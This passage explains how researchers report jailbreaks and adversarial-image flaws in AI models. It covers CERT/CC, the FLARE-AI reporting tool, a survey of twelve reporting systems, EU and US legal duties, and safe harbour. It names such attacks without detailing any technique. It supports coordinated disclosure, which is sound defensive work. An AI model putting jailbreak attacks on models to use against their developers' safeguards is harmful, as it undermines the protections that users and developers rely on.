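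A researcher can report a flaw to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) under a pseudonym. According to its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CERT/CC passes the reporter's contact details to the affected companies unless the reporter objects. The form accepts one file of up to 10 MB, which is enough for an adversarial image but not for a fine-tuned model. A notice above the form announced the planned launch of VINCE-NT, a separate system run by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. According to the notice, reporters were to use it for all reports to CISA after 17 November 2026.

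### Sending one report to several recipients

CERT/CC can notify only the organisations that it knows are affected. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of them. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), reporters would fill in a standard template and a coordination centre would tag each report. Organisations could subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta might follow "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency might follow reports that affect cybersecurity. The plan also includes rules for testing and legal protection for researchers who follow them in good faith.

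Tags would suit open-weight models particularly well. A company that had built a product on LLaVA-1.5 without saying so could subscribe to that model's tag and receive reports from researchers who didn't know the product existed. But attackers might also be able to subscribe, so the centre would have to check subscribers or leave out the details of the attack.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned part of this plan into a working reporting system. They first surveyed 12 existing systems and found that 3 allowed anonymous reports, 9 allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organisations. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, so a researcher reporting the same flaw to several recipients had to answer different questions each time.

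Four of the 12 forms belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and cover only their own systems. A report about an open-weight model from a university would have to go to one of the other eight:

| System | Allows anonymity | Allows public disclosure | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | No | Yes | No |
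| Mozilla's 0DIN | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | No | Yes | No |
| OECD framework | No | Yes | Yes |

Only CERT/CC offers all three. The OECD framework did not yet have a public form, and the AI Incident Database collects events that have appeared in the news, so it isn't suitable for reporting an unpublished attack.

The survey's finding that most systems allow public disclosure is compatible with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about confidentiality. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the survey covered the general forms for reporting security flaws, while the strict confidentiality agreements apply to their special programmes for jailbreaks. The survey's figure for coordination shows whether an organisation has a process for sharing reports, not how often the process is used. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports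 with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both.

A researcher using FLARE-AI is first asked whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI stops the normal process and shows guidance on contacting the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. An image attack that exists only in a laboratory would count as a vulnerability, since it could be misused but hasn't yet hurt anyone.

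On the reporting form, the researcher identifies the model, describes the flaw and its possible effects, and states any plans to publish. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longer version of the form has up to 30. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they need to know the exact version of the model and how the reporter accessed it. A useful report on MiniGPT-4 would also specify whether the model uses Vicuna or Llama 2 as its language model.

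FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other programs can read and suggests recipients based on the affected model and the type of flaw. It sends the report to each recipient the researcher chooses, which can include developers, government agencies, databases and coordinating bodies. It doesn't keep a central copy, and the researcher can also download the file and send it privately.

If the researcher selects CERT/CC, its staff review the report and decide whether to contact other affected developers and companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue a CVE number and a public note. Contacting others matters most for an open-weight model, because the person who found the flaw may know of only one product that contains it.

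Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws. The study doesn't measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The study also leaves for future work flaws that spread from one model to another through fine-tuning, which is how an attack on LLaVA would reach many of its derivatives. For now, a researcher with such an attack has to look for the derived models or rely on CERT/CC to do it.

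### Legal duties

A company that receives a report may have legal duties, but few current rules were written for jailbreaks of open models. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital components, including software. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, from 11 September 2026 manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report on a 14-day schedule.

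These deadlines apply to severe incidents and to vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. A private report of an attack image that has worked only in a laboratory would not normally trigger them. The Act applies only to products supplied commercially, so it probably covers a shopping assistant that a company sells but not a university's research weights. It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the Act, especially when the model leaks no data and only answers a user's harmful request.

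Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the reporting of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The duty to report applies only after an incident has happened, and it depends on how a company uses the model. Using FLARE-AI doesn't fulfil this duty, because it doesn't prepare reports in the form that regulators require.

In the United States, federal civilian agencies and many of the government's technology contractors must have a vulnerability disclosure policy. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, recommends that suppliers in general publish one. A company can follow this guidance and still exclude jailbreaks from its policy.

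### Legal protection for researchers

Open weights reduce the legal risk of finding a flaw. A researcher who attacks a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't enter anyone else's system or risk breaking a chatbot's terms of service, though the model's licence still applies. The risk grows when the researcher tries the same attack on a company's product, which may be the only way to show that the product is vulnerable.

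Some companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, but in only 18% of those that didn't. Salesforce offers one for attempts to penetrate its systems. A safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks, however. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that looking for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that a company which excludes jailbreaks from its programme may not extend the programme's legal protection to them either. A researcher who wants to test a live product should therefore get written permission first, or report the results from the downloaded model and let the company test the product itself.

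Another concern is Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing the technical protections on copyrighted works, including software, with limited exemptions for security research. The Copyright Office reviews the exemptions every three years, and researchers are asking for one that covers work on the trustworthiness of AI. The next review will start in October 2027, according to *Policy Pulse*.
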